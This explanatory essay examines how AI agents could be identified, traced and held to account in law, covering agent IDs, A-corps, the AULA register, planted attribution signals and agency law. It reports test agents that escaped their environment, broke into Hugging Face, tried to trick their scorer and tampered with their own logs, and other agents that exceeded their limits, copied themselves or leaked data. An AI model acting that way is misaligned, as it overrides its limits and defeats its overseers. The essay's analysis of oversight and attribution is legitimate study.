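An early proposal, *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), would give an identifier to each "instance" of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session with one user. Similarly, a tail number identifies one particular Boeing 747, and an inspector can use it to look up that plane's history.

The ID consists of an identifier, which is a unique string such as a system code followed by an instance code, and attributes, which are facts attached to it. Chan and colleagues suggest starting with three attributes: the system card (the developer's description of the system), a database of incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created. An ID could also include the user's identity, but they would reserve this for high-stakes uses and might show it only to the authorities.

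The deployer, the company that runs the AI for its users, would issue the ID and send it whenever the agent contacts an outside service. If the finance department's agent started a subagent to pay the suppliers, the bank would receive the subagent's ID with a link to the first agent. The bank would learn where the request came from, but the suggested attributes wouldn't show that the manager hadn't approved the payment.

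Someone could alter an ID on its way to the bank, forge one in a deployer's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Chan and colleagues think existing encryption and signature methods can deal with all three attacks. But these methods can't show whether the deployer is honest or the ID's attributes are correct. As of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating its system card, so a genuine ID could have linked to outdated information.

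Users could also avoid the links between parent and child instances by pasting an old conversation into a new session, so that the deployer sees two unrelated instances. The deployer could compare a user's sessions for similarities, but only by reading more of what the user writes. People could also lend their IDs or use them to make straw purchases for somebody else, which Chan and colleagues compare to buying alcohol for a minor.

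They recommend only limited experiments, mainly where agents make large payments or contact people, including through crowdwork platforms. A service could slow down agents that have no ID instead of blocking them. RentAHuman would be a good place to try IDs. Unlike the keys that agents already use there, a deployer's ID would show a worker which company ran the agent, and a court could then ask that company for its customer's name.

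### Thin and thick identity

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of "identifying an AI". Thin identity ties each act of an AI to a human principal. Thick identity separates AI agents from one another by sorting them into lasting units, each with coherent goals.

In one example, a user lets Claude speed up a home internet connection. Claude starts 17 copies of itself, consults a service built on an OpenAI model and sends out a cluster of small Qwen models. Three months later, two FBI agents arrive because the home network has been using a defence contractor's access points. Thin identity would connect the decision to use those access points to the user or to whoever ran one of the other services. Thick identity would settle how many agents took part, including whether the original Claude and its 17 copies count as 18 agents or one.

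Arbel and colleagues think the law will need thick identity because people often can't predict or supervise what their agents do. When an employee attacks a customer, the law can punish the employee as well as the employer. Penalties on an AI could work similarly, but only if they set back the goals that produced the harm. If Anna always takes the blame for her twin Betty, and Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If the twins only care that at least one of them succeeds, punishing either one alone won't work, and the law should treat them as a single agent.

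Thin identity is more urgent in the supplier case. The bank wants to know which company sent the subagent, and it hardly matters whether the subagent and its parent count as one agent or two. Thick identity would matter if the bank banned the agent, because somebody would have to decide whether the ban also covered an identical copy started the next morning. But the bank could avoid that question by banning the operator.

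### How an A-corp would work

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which people own and AIs run. It would work like this:

1. One or more people set up the A-corp and go on record as its owners. If they sell it, the sale takes effect only once it is publicly recorded.
2. A national register gives the A-corp a unique number and stores its public keys.
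3. The owners give the matching private key to an AI manager. With this key, the manager can sign contracts, spend the A-corp's money and settle its lawsuits.
4. The manager issues limited tokens to other AIs. One may inspect network settings but not change them, and another may spend up to $100.
5. A bank or supplier checks the signature and the limits against the register. If an agent exceeds its limits, the transaction fails, as a card payment does above the card's limit.
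6. Anyone the A-corp harms can sue it. The owners can lose what they invested, and a court can sometimes reach their personal assets too, for example if the A-corp had too little capital or served to hide a fraud.

The tokens resemble those that security researchers have designed for ordinary agents, but here they have a legal effect. Any act that carries the A-corp's certificate counts as the A-corp's own, even if a subagent misused its token. An operator therefore couldn't blame a subagent like the ones that sent out the cardiology note in MasDrift. Acts without the certificate don't legally count as the A-corp's.

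People could then escape blame by simply leaving the certificate out. Arbel and colleagues would therefore require agents to use an A-corp when they take economically significant actions, and require businesses to check that they do. A business that failed to check might share the liability. Arbel and colleagues don't think customer demand would be enough, since a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with it, and some buyers and sellers would prefer not to know.

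It is unclear who could look up the owners of A-corps. Arbel and colleagues write that A-corps "publicly tie AI actions to known humans", but also that the other party to a deal needn't learn the owner's name, just as a shop needn't learn who is behind a card number. Whoever sets up an A-corp register would have to decide whether the public can see the owners' names, much as European judges did when they closed company-ownership registers to the public.

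Marek could also get his sister Ana to own an A-corp for him, and every signature would then reliably lead to her. Even an honest owner may know little about what the company is doing, because A-corps are meant to operate without continuous human oversight. This is close to Knobel's case of a founder who leaves every decision to AI. An A-corp does have its own money to pay victims, but Arbel and colleagues leave open how much.

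### Whether scarcity makes agents coherent

Arbel and colleagues claim that A-corps would produce thick identity without anyone having to work out an AI's goals. Whatever an agent is trying to do, it needs money and especially computing power, and under their scheme the A-corp holds both. An AI with the master key therefore has a strong reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals, since it could lose everything by choosing badly and would have no legal remedy. Suppose one Claude instance has to book a flight to Istanbul and another is trying to send the same traveller to Copenhagen. If the first holds the key, it might let the second look up taxis to the airport but not buy tickets.

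Some managers will choose badly, and their A-corps will run out of money and stop. Arbel and colleagues expect the remaining A-corps to behave like single agents with coherent goals, and therefore to try to avoid fines.

This is plausible because human firms work roughly this way, but there is little evidence that AIs would manage an A-corp like this. Arbel and colleagues have built an interactive simulation in which language models respond to changing legal incentives, but responding to a penalty is easier than guarding a shared budget for months against colleagues with other aims. In MasDrift, lead agents often dropped the user's limits or narrowed other agents' permissions too far. A careful manager would do neither, though these agents had nothing to lose.

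The argument that market selection will remove bad A-corps also looks weak. Running out of money eliminates companies that lose money, and those aren't necessarily the ones with muddled goals. An owner can keep funding a badly run A-corp, and one that harms people who never find out whom to sue might do very well. While the market is weeding out the bad ones, their victims bear any losses the A-corps can't cover, unless a court makes the owners pay.

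Arbel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that if an AI spends the A-corp's money on its own aims, the human owner might take all the assets as dividends and close the company. They think a sensible owner might instead let a successful AI keep some of them as a kind of salary. The AI's incentive to avoid fines therefore depends partly on how much the owner lets it keep. That incentive is weaker still for a subagent that exists for ten minutes, because a fine next year can't affect anything it is trying to do.

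Arbel and colleagues answer three objections, including the charge that they treat software as if it had desires and fears. They reply to this charge that the scheme only requires AIs to behave as if they were pursuing goals. That seems fair, but the scheme then depends on a prediction about behaviour that somebody should test.

Another worry is that an AI might behave well until it was powerful enough to turn on people, and that an A-corp would help it gain that power. Proponents of A-corps reply that authorities can see and confiscate an A-corp's assets, that an AI doing well within the law has less reason to break it, and that other A-corps would want to stop a rogue one. Confiscation helps only if the authorities act before the AI can resist.

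They respond to the objection that AI-run companies might end up owning much of the economy by saying that the wealth from automation has to go somewhere. Without A-corps, they argue, it might go to a few AI developers, whereas governments could tax A-corps and voters could restrict them.

They also mention criminals who switch identities, but none of these replies deals with that. In another footnote, they expect the cost of registering and funding each A-corp to discourage people from creating huge numbers of them. It might, but an operator who has been barred needs to create only one more A-corp to continue.

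### AULA and the agents that agents create

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) sets out the most detailed registration scheme, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). An independent register links each AI system to an identified person or company. One document in the system's entry records who created the agent and who owns it. Another, the mandate, records what the agent may do and when it must ask a person. Software attached to the agent compares each proposed act with the mandate and with any contract between the parties. It then normally allows the act, blocks it or refers it to a named person.

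When an agent creates a subagent, the subagent gets a "child entry" beneath its parent's, with permissions no wider than the parent's. The child entry stays on record after the subagent is gone, so an investigator could connect a payment to the company months later. Cancelling the parent's authority also cancels the child's. If an agent's operator disappears, the agent loses its authority when its credential expires or it misses a scheduled check-in.

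This would suit the finance manager better than an ID alone, because the entry records the agent's authority as well as its origin. A worker that tried to issue the batch early would exceed its mandate, and the software would block the payment or refer it to him.

The register would reject entries with unclear ownership, and it could link owners to a national digital identity. That should keep out blank and invented names, but not Ana, whose ownership would look clear. The public could search the register by agent but not by owner. The registrar would hold the owners' names and disclose them as the law allowed. Reporters therefore couldn't look up everything one person owned, which is what *Le Monde* and its partners did with the Luxembourg company register.

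Most of the people who wrote the proposal work for Nooriam, a company that has applied for provisional patents on the design, most recently on November 18, 2026. Three of them also work for LexChip, which has filed another application. The writers want governments to make registration a condition of doing business. They describe the protocols as open but state that the paper grants no licence under the patents. They also cite an estimate, from a law firm that three of the writers founded, that infrastructure for machine-readable legal documents could bring Australia $18.22 billion in its fifth year. A government should find out who would be paid before making the design compulsory, though these interests don't make the design wrong.

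Blycha and colleagues are open about many of the weaknesses, and list eight limits:

- Badly drafted rules can do more harm than good.
- The system often detects a mismatch between two parties' records only after the act.
- A contract between two companies doesn't settle what they owe an outsider.
- Determined people can operate outside the system.
- A subagent gets no credential if the software that starts it doesn't support the scheme.
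- People may approve requests without evaluating them.
- The law hasn't settled whether an AI could be a legal person.
- Military decisions would still need human judgement.

The list does not include nominee owners. A simulation comparing AULA with existing controls is running on a supercomputer but has not produced results yet. Blycha and colleagues expect the benefits to grow with the share of agents that register.

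### "Know your agent" checks and the rules that exist

A "know your agent" check would extend banks' "know your customer" checks to the software that acts for those customers. A bank would find out which agent was contacting it, which customer the agent acted for and what that customer had authorised it to do.

Blycha and colleagues report that some banks have begun to block outside agents from customer accounts. They quote a former head of AI at Morgan Stanley, who explained that there are no agreed standards for verifying an agent, establishing what the customer authorised or deciding who is liable. In July 2026, the Emerging Payments Association Asia, whose working group on agent payments includes HSBC as a founding member, reported a similar lack of agreement across the Asia-Pacific region about who pays when an agent exceeds its mandate.

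Companies can already buy systems that track their own agents. Idira, from the security firm Palo Alto Networks, lists each agent in an inventory and issues it credentials for a single task. Blycha and colleagues point out that such products give an outsider evidence of an agent's identity and technical access, but the deploying company still writes the policy, and a contract has to settle who bears the loss. Model providers also know which account an agent runs on, but if the account belongs to a reseller, they may not know the final user.

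The binding rules cover much less than the proposals. American banks must form a reasonable belief about an account holder's true identity, but this rule doesn't cover the software that logs in. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024 and takes effect in stages, requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, but not whose it is. It also requires providers of certain high-risk systems to register themselves and their systems in an EU database before putting the systems on the market. Blycha and colleagues think most agents probably fall outside this requirement, and registration doesn't control how a system behaves afterwards.

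Agent IDs, A-corps and AULA are still proposals, as is a scheme by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach that Blycha and colleagues describe. Its basic tier gives an agent a number, the next offers legal protection in return for more information, and the top tier requires a bond. The bond is a good idea because it provides some money even if the registered owner has none. Tracing who paid for it may also identify the person behind a nominee who has no money.

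Suppose Marek uses an AI agent to bid for city contracts, but Ana registers the agent in her name. The table shows how well each scheme would work in this case.

| Scheme | Who could stay out | Who checks the entry | Whose name the city would find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent IDs | Anyone who runs a model privately or whose deployer issues no IDs | The deployer, which vouches for its own customers | Ana's at best, if she holds the account |
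| A-corps | In a lighter version, agents outside high-risk fields | A public register checks the keys, but how it would check the owners is left open | Ana's, if the register shows owners |
| AULA | Anyone, until governments or business partners insist | An independent registrar, perhaps using national digital identities | Ana's, if the registrar discloses it |
| EU database | Providers of most agents | Providers enter their own details | The provider's, if the system is covered |

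None of them would lead to Marek. A register that also recorded who controls the agent's resources would be more likely to identify him. Marek could put the resources in Ana's name too, but he would then depend on her whenever he wanted to change or stop the agent.

### Private copies of open models

Anyone with a suitable computer can download an open model and run an agent on it. No deployer is involved, so nobody issues the agent an ID or checks who is running it.

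Chan and colleagues leave this problem to later work, but suggest an automatic service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues free security certificates to websites. This would avoid locking out honest hobbyists. But a certificate only proves that somebody controls a web address, and an automatic agent ID would only prove that somebody held a key, much like the IDs on RentAHuman. Someone would still have to check the holder's identity to attach a name to the ID.

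An operator with a private copy can also change the software. Arbel and colleagues mention a version of OpenAI's open model that volunteers have stripped of most of its safeguards. Anyone who can do that can remove an instruction to show credentials. Blycha and colleagues accept that they can't keep control of a software agent once its operator moves it to a computer their controls don't cover.

Both groups therefore rely on everyone else to turn unregistered agents away. An agent that can't open an account, rent computing power or sign a contract can do much less harm. That seems the right place for the check, because even a private agent has to deal with somebody to move money. But turning agents away doesn't stop them from using computing power that their operator already owns or that they steal. Blycha and colleagues cite an Anthropic test from October 2026 in which an open model copied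 itself to all eight machines on a network in four of five trials. The researchers had made the machines trivially easy to break into, so the test is weak evidence about well-defended networks.

An unregistered agent can also pass as a person. Arbel and colleagues would impose no new requirements on people who act for themselves, so an operator could avoid registration by giving the agent a person's password and letting it use an ordinary browser. Chan and colleagues suggest using CAPTCHA-like tests to decide who must show an ID, but only as a stopgap, because software is getting better at passing them.

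A service could close this gap by identifying every user, human or not, as banks do with account holders. But a discussion forum that did this would take away its members' anonymity to detect AI agents.

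## Tracing an act back to the operator afterwards

When an unregistered agent causes harm, someone has to find out who ran it. Security researchers use the term "attribution" for linking an observed act to the person or organisation responsible.

### What the victim and the model provider can see

Suppose a retailer uses an agent to watch a competitor's prices, and a configuration mistake makes the agent request the same pages millions of times an hour, which severely slows the competitor's website. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example to explain why such an agent is hard to trace.

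The website's owner can see the requests, their times and the network addresses they came from, but these may lead only to a cloud company. The model provider, which hosts the agent's language model, has a record of what the model read and wrote and which account it was working for. But the provider can't see the requests, because the agent's tools run on computers the retailer controls. Neither record connects the slow website to the retailer.

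Human attackers are hard to trace for similar reasons. Chocron and colleagues accept that investigators can already solve individual cases by combining platform records, network logs, payment trails and court orders. They argue that agents will cause too many incidents to handle this way. They support this partly by analogy with software flaws, where reports rose 263% between 2020 and 2025 and the American agency that catalogues them fell behind. The forecast is plausible, but they don't count how many agent incidents have gone unsolved.

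### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their permitted environment, cooperated without permission and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main intrusion lasted from July 11 to July 13.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the whole attack to an autonomous agent system. The company had used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, but it still didn't know which model had powered the agents, or whether a provider hosted that model or the attacker ran it privately. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible.

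On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. (Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* lists this contact under July 16, but OpenAI's own report gives July 17.) On July 19, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. Staff traced it to a security test and began stopping the test, but they had not yet seen any sign of a connection to Hugging Face.

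OpenAI's staff found the connection on July 20. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents had stored files in an outside account, and the staff found login credentials for Hugging Face in those files. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the attack on its systems. Hugging Face had also found the outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible.

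OpenAI learned of the breach about a week after it happened, although there had been earlier warnings (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). An internal team noticed some of the unauthorised behaviour in late May, and staff who investigated an alert on June 27 advised that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

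Chocron and colleagues cite the incident as an example of split evidence, and it mostly fits. But the name of an OpenAI server was a strong clue, and it is unclear when Hugging Face first noticed it. The case was also easier than most because OpenAI was both the operator and the model provider, so once the two companies had compared records, nobody had to work out which of a provider's customers had run the agents.

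The provider's records also helped explain the attack. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. They told Forlini that the agents had mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. Hugging Face's logs recorded what the agents did on its systems, but not this reasoning.

### An operator who doesn't know

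The hidden owner of a front company normally knows about the arrangement and could confess to it. But on July 17, OpenAI did not know that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. If the police had asked every AI company whether its agents were responsible, OpenAI could have said no in good faith.

Investigators therefore can't count on finding a person who knows the answer, and have to compare records. But an operator who meant no harm has less reason to obstruct the investigation. OpenAI preserved the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face about the credentials, while Marek would probably have destroyed whatever linked him to Ana's company.

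Records are useful only if the agents can't change them. Forlini writes that METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had put a lot of work into tampering with the logs of their own actions. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that reach its graders and monitors.

### A signal in what the agent reads

The stolen credentials happened to work as a marker, because they were distinctive and turned up in both companies' investigations. Chocron and colleagues propose planting such markers deliberately. In the case of the overloaded website, their protocol would work like this:

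1. The website's owner reports the problem to an authorised investigator, such as the police or a platform's abuse team.
2. The investigator puts an unusual product code on a page that the agent keeps requesting, and records when the agent collects it.
3. The investigator sends the code and a short time window to every participating model provider.
4. Each provider searches the text that its models received during that window. A provider that finds the code looks up the account, and can then warn the retailer, suspend the account or pass the result to the investigator.

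If the agent accepts messages, the investigator can put the code in a reply. If it chooses its own destinations, the investigator has to guess where it will go next. If the guess is wrong, the agent never reads the code, but the mistake doesn't cause a false accusation.

Product codes work well when the operator isn't hiding, so this simple version suits accidents, where ownership law helps least. But a code disappears if software summarises the page before the model reads it, or if an operator deliberately rewrites everything that comes in.

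Chocron and colleagues therefore also use signals that depend on meaning or style. In a conversation, the investigator might write as an angry customer who keeps returning to one topic. Many real customers do that too, so the investigator combines several such properties. From a list of *n* properties, the investigator secretly picks a random set *K* of *k* properties and works them into the text. If *P* is the set of properties that the provider detects in a session, the session matches when

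|*P* ∩ *K*| ≥ *m*

At least *m* of the chosen properties must be present. Choosing five properties from a list of 30 gives 142,506 possible sets. The operator may know the whole list, as long as he doesn't know which properties the investigator picked.

### Detection rates and false matches

Chocron and colleagues tested the method in three settings. The first used synthetic conversations, such as those a scam or customer-service agent might have. The second used real web pages of the kind an agent might collect. In the third, an agent tried to solve 15 hacking exercises in an isolated environment.

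Searches for exact codes found every code that reached the model. Some never did, but each of the best-placed codes reached it more than 60% of the time, even when a language model first extracted the page's content.

The table shows results for signals based on meaning, with five properties planted each time. "Rephrasing" means a program reworded everything the agent read. "Targeted rewriting" means the program also had the full list of possible properties and tried to replace any it found.

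| Setting | Properties needed for a match | Found, no disguise | Found after rephrasing | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions that matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

If 100,000 conversations are active during the window, a false-match rate of 1.5% produces 1,500 false matches and at most one correct one. A stricter rule, with nine properties planted and six needed for a match, lowered the false-match rate to 0.2%, but the search found only 79% of the marked conversations. That rule would still leave 200 innocent conversations on the list.

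The investigator could plant a second, new set and keep only the conversations that matched both times. If the two searches were independent, fewer than one of the 100,000 innocent conversations would remain on average, but the right one would remain only about 62% of the time. The searches probably wouldn't be fully independent, because a conversation that happens to show many of the listed properties is likely to match again. Chocron and colleagues treat the result as a ranked list for the provider's staff to review, which seems right because a match alone is too weak to justify suspending anyone.

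The detection rates could also be worse in practice. The researchers did not test the method on a real provider's logs. In the web and hacking tests, the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made the signals easier to detect. The false-match rate for hacking comes from only 150 sessions.

### The cost of disguising the signal

Chocron and colleagues claim that an operator can't remove these signals without harming the agent's work, because the investigator builds them from information the agent needs. For example, a scam agent that can't tell whether its victim is angry will choose worse replies.

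The tests partly support this. Targeted rewriting cut the share of hacking exercises that the agent solved from 39% to 17% with six properties planted, and from 31% to 9% with seven. Planting the properties seems to have lowered the share too, since the agent solved 46% of the exercises without them. In conversations with nine properties planted, rewriting doubled the length of the messages and removed more than a quarter of the names and numbers, but the search still found 84.7% of those conversations.

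But rewriting was most effective in the conversations with only five properties, where it hid about four in five of them, and the researchers didn't measure how much it harmed the agent there. They acknowledge that they measured damage in different settings, and that these measurements don't show how much harm came with each drop in the table. A better rewriting program might also do less harm.

The evidence is stronger for an operator who tries to avoid detection by dropping suspicious sessions. Since he doesn't know which properties the investigator chose, he has to drop every session that contains enough properties from the whole list. Under strict matching rules, this meant discarding 84% of unmarked conversations, enough that a scammer would lose most of his victims, as well as 46% of web pages and 43% of hacking sessions.

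### Where a search finds nothing

A search can succeed only if a provider has the text. An operator who runs an open model on his own computers leaves no text with a provider. Chocron and colleagues exclude this case, arguing that even serious attackers rely on hosted models. They cite a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's Claude Code against about thirty targets. But privately run models can already do demanding security work. When commercial models refused to process the attack data, Hugging Face analysed it with an open model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines.

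Delegation can also lead the search to someone other than the operator. Suppose a subagent running on one provider's model reads the marked page and sends a summary to a lead agent running on another provider's model. The code may appear only in the first provider's logs. If a separate company runs the subagent as a service, the match will lead to that company, which must then search its own records for the customer. Each company in the chain adds another request and another set of logs that may be missing.

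An account can also lead investigators to the wrong person. OpenAI found that during the incident its agents had used publicly exposed credentials for four accounts on four other online services. Anyone who traced the activity to one of those accounts would have reached a user who apparently had nothing to do with the test. That user would resemble a nominee who doesn't know about the arrangement, except that the user never agreed to anything.

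Logs may also be deleted before anyone searches them. Nine days passed between the first break-in at Hugging Face and the discovery of the link. A provider that deleted its logs after a week would by then have lost those from the first two days. Chocron and colleagues assume that providers keep logs for a limited time, but don't specify how long. If a customer has arranged for the provider to keep no logs, there are none to search.

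The search would also have to cover the provider's own tests. If OpenAI had searched only its customers' sessions in July, it would have found no match and might have told Hugging Face that its models weren't involved.

### Who may ask for a search

To find one agent, a provider has to search every session in the time window, and nearly all of them belong to people who have done nothing wrong. The provider runs the search itself, so the investigator doesn't read these people's text. A false match could still lead the provider's staff to review an innocent customer's account.

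Even a correct match shows only that a session contained the marked text. If the investigator planted the signal in a private conversation, hardly anyone else could have read it, but a signal on a public web page might have been read by an unrelated person's shopping assistant.

A government could exploit this by putting an unusual phrase in an article that dissidents are likely to read, then asking providers to identify the people whose AI assistants had opened it. Under the protocol, the provider keeps each request secret from the operator. That is sensible when the operator is a criminal, but here it would leave the readers with no chance to object.

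Chocron and colleagues would accept requests only from authorised parties, limit the number of requests and keep records for auditors. The provider's abuse team or a legal process would review a match before anyone acted on it. These safeguards would probably stop a stalker who posed as a victim, but they would do less against a government that decides for itself who is authorised. Requiring an independent court to approve each search would help, but it would slow urgent cases, and some countries have no such court.

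### Following payments and computing bills

When the names on a company's documents are false or belong to nominees, financial investigators trace the money. Running an agent costs money too, so payments might reveal who operates it. Chocron and colleagues mention financial trails as part of ordinary investigations but don't test them, so it is unclear how well this would work.

Suppose Ana opens an account with a model provider and Marek pays the monthly bill by card. The provider's records name Ana as the customer, but the bank that issued the card should be able to identify Marek. Investigators couldn't trace the operator this way if the card were stolen, and they would have another company to question if the payment went through a reseller.

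Computing bills could also help trace the operators of some private models, which the search for planted signals can't reach. An operator who rents computers to run an open model has to pay the hosting company, and a network address in the victim's logs may identify that company. This method fails if the operator owns the computers or has broken into somebody else's.

A bill is much weaker evidence of a particular act than a log. It may record how much computing an account used each hour, but not what the agent read or did. Investigators could compare the hours of heavy use with the times of an attack, but many other accounts would have been busy then too, so this would work better for checking a suspect than for finding one. Heavy use may also not look unusual. The agents in the Hugging Face incident used a great deal of computing, but OpenAI had deliberately allowed for that to measure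 their full abilities.

Bills have some practical advantages over logs. Businesses usually keep accounts for years, and a payment record reveals less about a customer's private life than a transcript does, so a provider might keep billing records long after deleting the conversations.

Investigators also have to choose which payments to follow. Nobody profited from the attack in the Hugging Face incident, so following the proceeds would have led nowhere, but asking who had supplied the computing would have led to OpenAI. When an agent oversteps without anyone wanting it to, the payments for running it are likely to be the better lead. In a planned fraud, the proceeds may be better, because Marek can let Ana pay the computing bill but will want the profits himself.

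## Who answers for an act done through another

Finding out who ran an agent doesn't settle whether that person must pay for the harm it did or whether a court can punish them. Different rules govern payment and punishment, and judges and lawmakers wrote most of them with human intermediaries in mind.

These rules don't matter much for the early supplier payment unless it harms someone, because the company owed the suppliers the money anyway. Suppose the company's account is short that day. To cover the batch, a subagent collects $50,000 from a customer by direct debit, a month before it is due, and the customer then can't pay its staff. This might be drift, because the subagent's brief said only "complete the supplier batch". It might be a workaround by a lead agent that knew it wasn't allowed to issue payments. Or the purchasing officer may have set up the chain to get money to his cousin's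 firm without putting his own name on the payment.

### Acts within an agent's authority

A principal has to accept the consequences of what an agent does within its authority. Cheong, Hua and colleagues say in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that this includes the agent's mistakes and judgement calls the principal would not have made.

Actual authority covers what the principal has told the agent to do or reasonably led it to believe it may do. The manager said to issue nothing without his approval, so no agent in the chain had actual authority to pay. But a company can create apparent authority when its own conduct gives an outsider good reason to think somebody may act for it. A supplier that receives money from the company's usual account can normally treat the payment as the company's, even if the restriction got lost or an agent worked around it. The cousin's firm couldn't treat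 it that way if the cousin knew the officer wasn't allowed to approve the payment.

The customer who lost $50,000 didn't rely on anyone's apparent authority, so needs a different argument. The simplest is that the software was never a separate agent. The American Restatement of Agency treats a program as an instrument of whoever uses it, and on that view the company itself took the money.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) had a similar outcome. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for a trip after his grandmother's death. It wrongly told him he could apply for the discount after travelling. The tribunal understood the airline to argue that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. It rejected that argument and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees, because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.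 Blycha and colleagues cite the rejection of the airline's argument as authority on the responsibility of companies that deploy AI.

The decision came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia and doesn't bind other courts. The chatbot also did no more than give information, on a subject it was meant to discuss. Still, it would be surprising if a court let a company disown a program that took money when an airline couldn't disown one that gave bad advice. Some businesses accept responsibility without a court ruling. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) mentions an owner who honoured the wrong prices that AI tools had quoted to customers.

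### Employees and freelancers

An employer has to pay for wrongs that its employees commit within the scope of their employment, even if the employer was careful. Lawyers call this rule *respondeat superior*, "let the master answer". An act can fall within that scope even if the employer forbade it. If a clerk in the finance department had taken the $50,000 while trying to get the batch out, the customer could probably recover it from the company.

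The rule generally doesn't cover independent contractors. If the agent had hired the freelance bookkeeper and she had taken the money, the customer might have to show that the company chose or supervised her carelessly. Handing work to a freelancer can therefore get around a software permission and also weaken a victim's claim.

A subagent is neither an employee nor a contractor. Courts decide whether an employee's act falls within the scope of employment partly by asking whether the failing was foreseeable in that job and whether the employee was acting for personal reasons. For example, being drunk during working hours can fall within the scope for a seaman but not for a truck driver. Cheong and colleagues argue that this test doesn't work for AI agents, which don't get drunk or tired and usually have no private business.

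*Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier anonymous paper that shares much of its text with theirs, proposes treating everything an AI agent does wrong as within the scope and holding the provider fully responsible. This would make drift and the workaround easy to decide, since nobody could argue that the agent was acting on business of its own. But several companies might count as the provider, including the model's developer and the firm that sells the finance software, neither of which knew that this manager wanted to approve payments first. It seems better for the operator to answer to the customer and then recover what it can from its software suppliers.

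Employer liability may be hardest to apply to the purchasing officer's acts, even though he is the only employee who did anything wrong. He was serving his cousin, so the company could argue that he was acting outside his job.

### The dispute over agency law

Legal scholars disagree about how much of this law should apply to AI agents. Kolt finds it useful for identifying problems, such as an agent that knows more than its principal or has too much discretion. But he thinks the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and penalties might not work on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at a speed and scale people can't follow.

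Desai and Riedl treat agency law as a list of harms to prevent through engineering, rather than applying it directly to the software. Much of the prevention would happen at the interfaces agents use to reach other companies' services. In the payment example, a bank's interface could refuse any debit that arrives before its due date. They also propose that developers train agents to avoid conflicts of interest, and that agents explain their actions so that users can stop or reverse them.

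Cheong and colleagues are more sceptical, because agency law assumes that each agent answers to a principal who controls it, while an AI agent's behaviour depends on the company that trained the model, the one that hosts it, the developer of the application and the user. They also doubt that AI agents can meet the duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience that human agents owe. In one case they cite, an agent reset a whole mail server to delete a single email. In another, agents gave out 124 emails with sensitive personal details after someone other than the owner said the request was urgent. A human agent might lose a licence or a career for this, but such penalties don't apply to an AI agent.

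These positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest, because none of these scholars expects much from penalising the software. The sceptics' objection is strong against telling users that an AI agent owes them loyalty, but weaker against making operators compensate outsiders. The customer needs to know which company to sue, but doesn't need the subagent to be loyal to anyone.

A court can also treat the firm that supplies an AI system as the agent. *Agents Aren't Agents* imagines a literary agency, LitAI, that uses software to pitch manuscripts to publishers. LitAI would be the author's agent and would be responsible for everything the software did.

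*Mobley v. Workday* is a real case with some of the same features. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through employers that used Workday's screening software, and that the software discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. In July 2024, a federal court in California let him proceed with his claim that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025, the court let him pursue the age claim on behalf of other applicants over 40 too. Neither ruling decided whether Workday had discriminated.

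If other courts follow this reasoning, the firm that sells the finance software might be liable too, at least where an employer or another customer has delegated a real decision to it. *Agents Aren't Agents* warns that providers can cap their liability in their terms of service. Such a cap might stop the finance department from recovering its loss, but the customer who lost $50,000 never agreed to those terms.

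### Crimes committed through somebody innocent

Criminal law has long held people responsible for crimes they commit through others. Under American federal law, a person who knowingly helps with another's crime is as guilty as the one who commits it. That rule requires two guilty people, but a second, Section 2(b) of the federal criminal code, requires only one. As published in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Principals* (2011), Section 2(b) applies to anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" that would be an offence if he "or another" did it directly.

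In 1948, Congress added a rule to remove any doubt about crimes committed through an "innocent agent or instrumentality". The Congressional Research Service's *Accomplices, Aiding and Abetting, and the Like* (2020) explains that the rule covers people who act through unwitting intermediaries.

The words "or another" help courts convict people who act through a front. *United States v. Ruffin* (Second Circuit, 1979) concerned a law against misusing federal anti-poverty money, which applied only to people connected with an agency that received it. Ruffin had no such connection, but he caused an innocent person who did have one to misuse the money. The court upheld his conviction, holding that his own lack of a connection was no defense.

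This rule fits the purchasing officer well. If sending company money to his cousin's firm was fraud, he committed it, even if a bookkeeper made the payment believing it was routine. Using a subagent wouldn't protect him from liability either. "Instrumentality" seems broad enough to cover software, and a prosecutor might not need the word, since stealing with a computer program is still theft. If the bookkeeper knew about the fraud, she would be guilty too.

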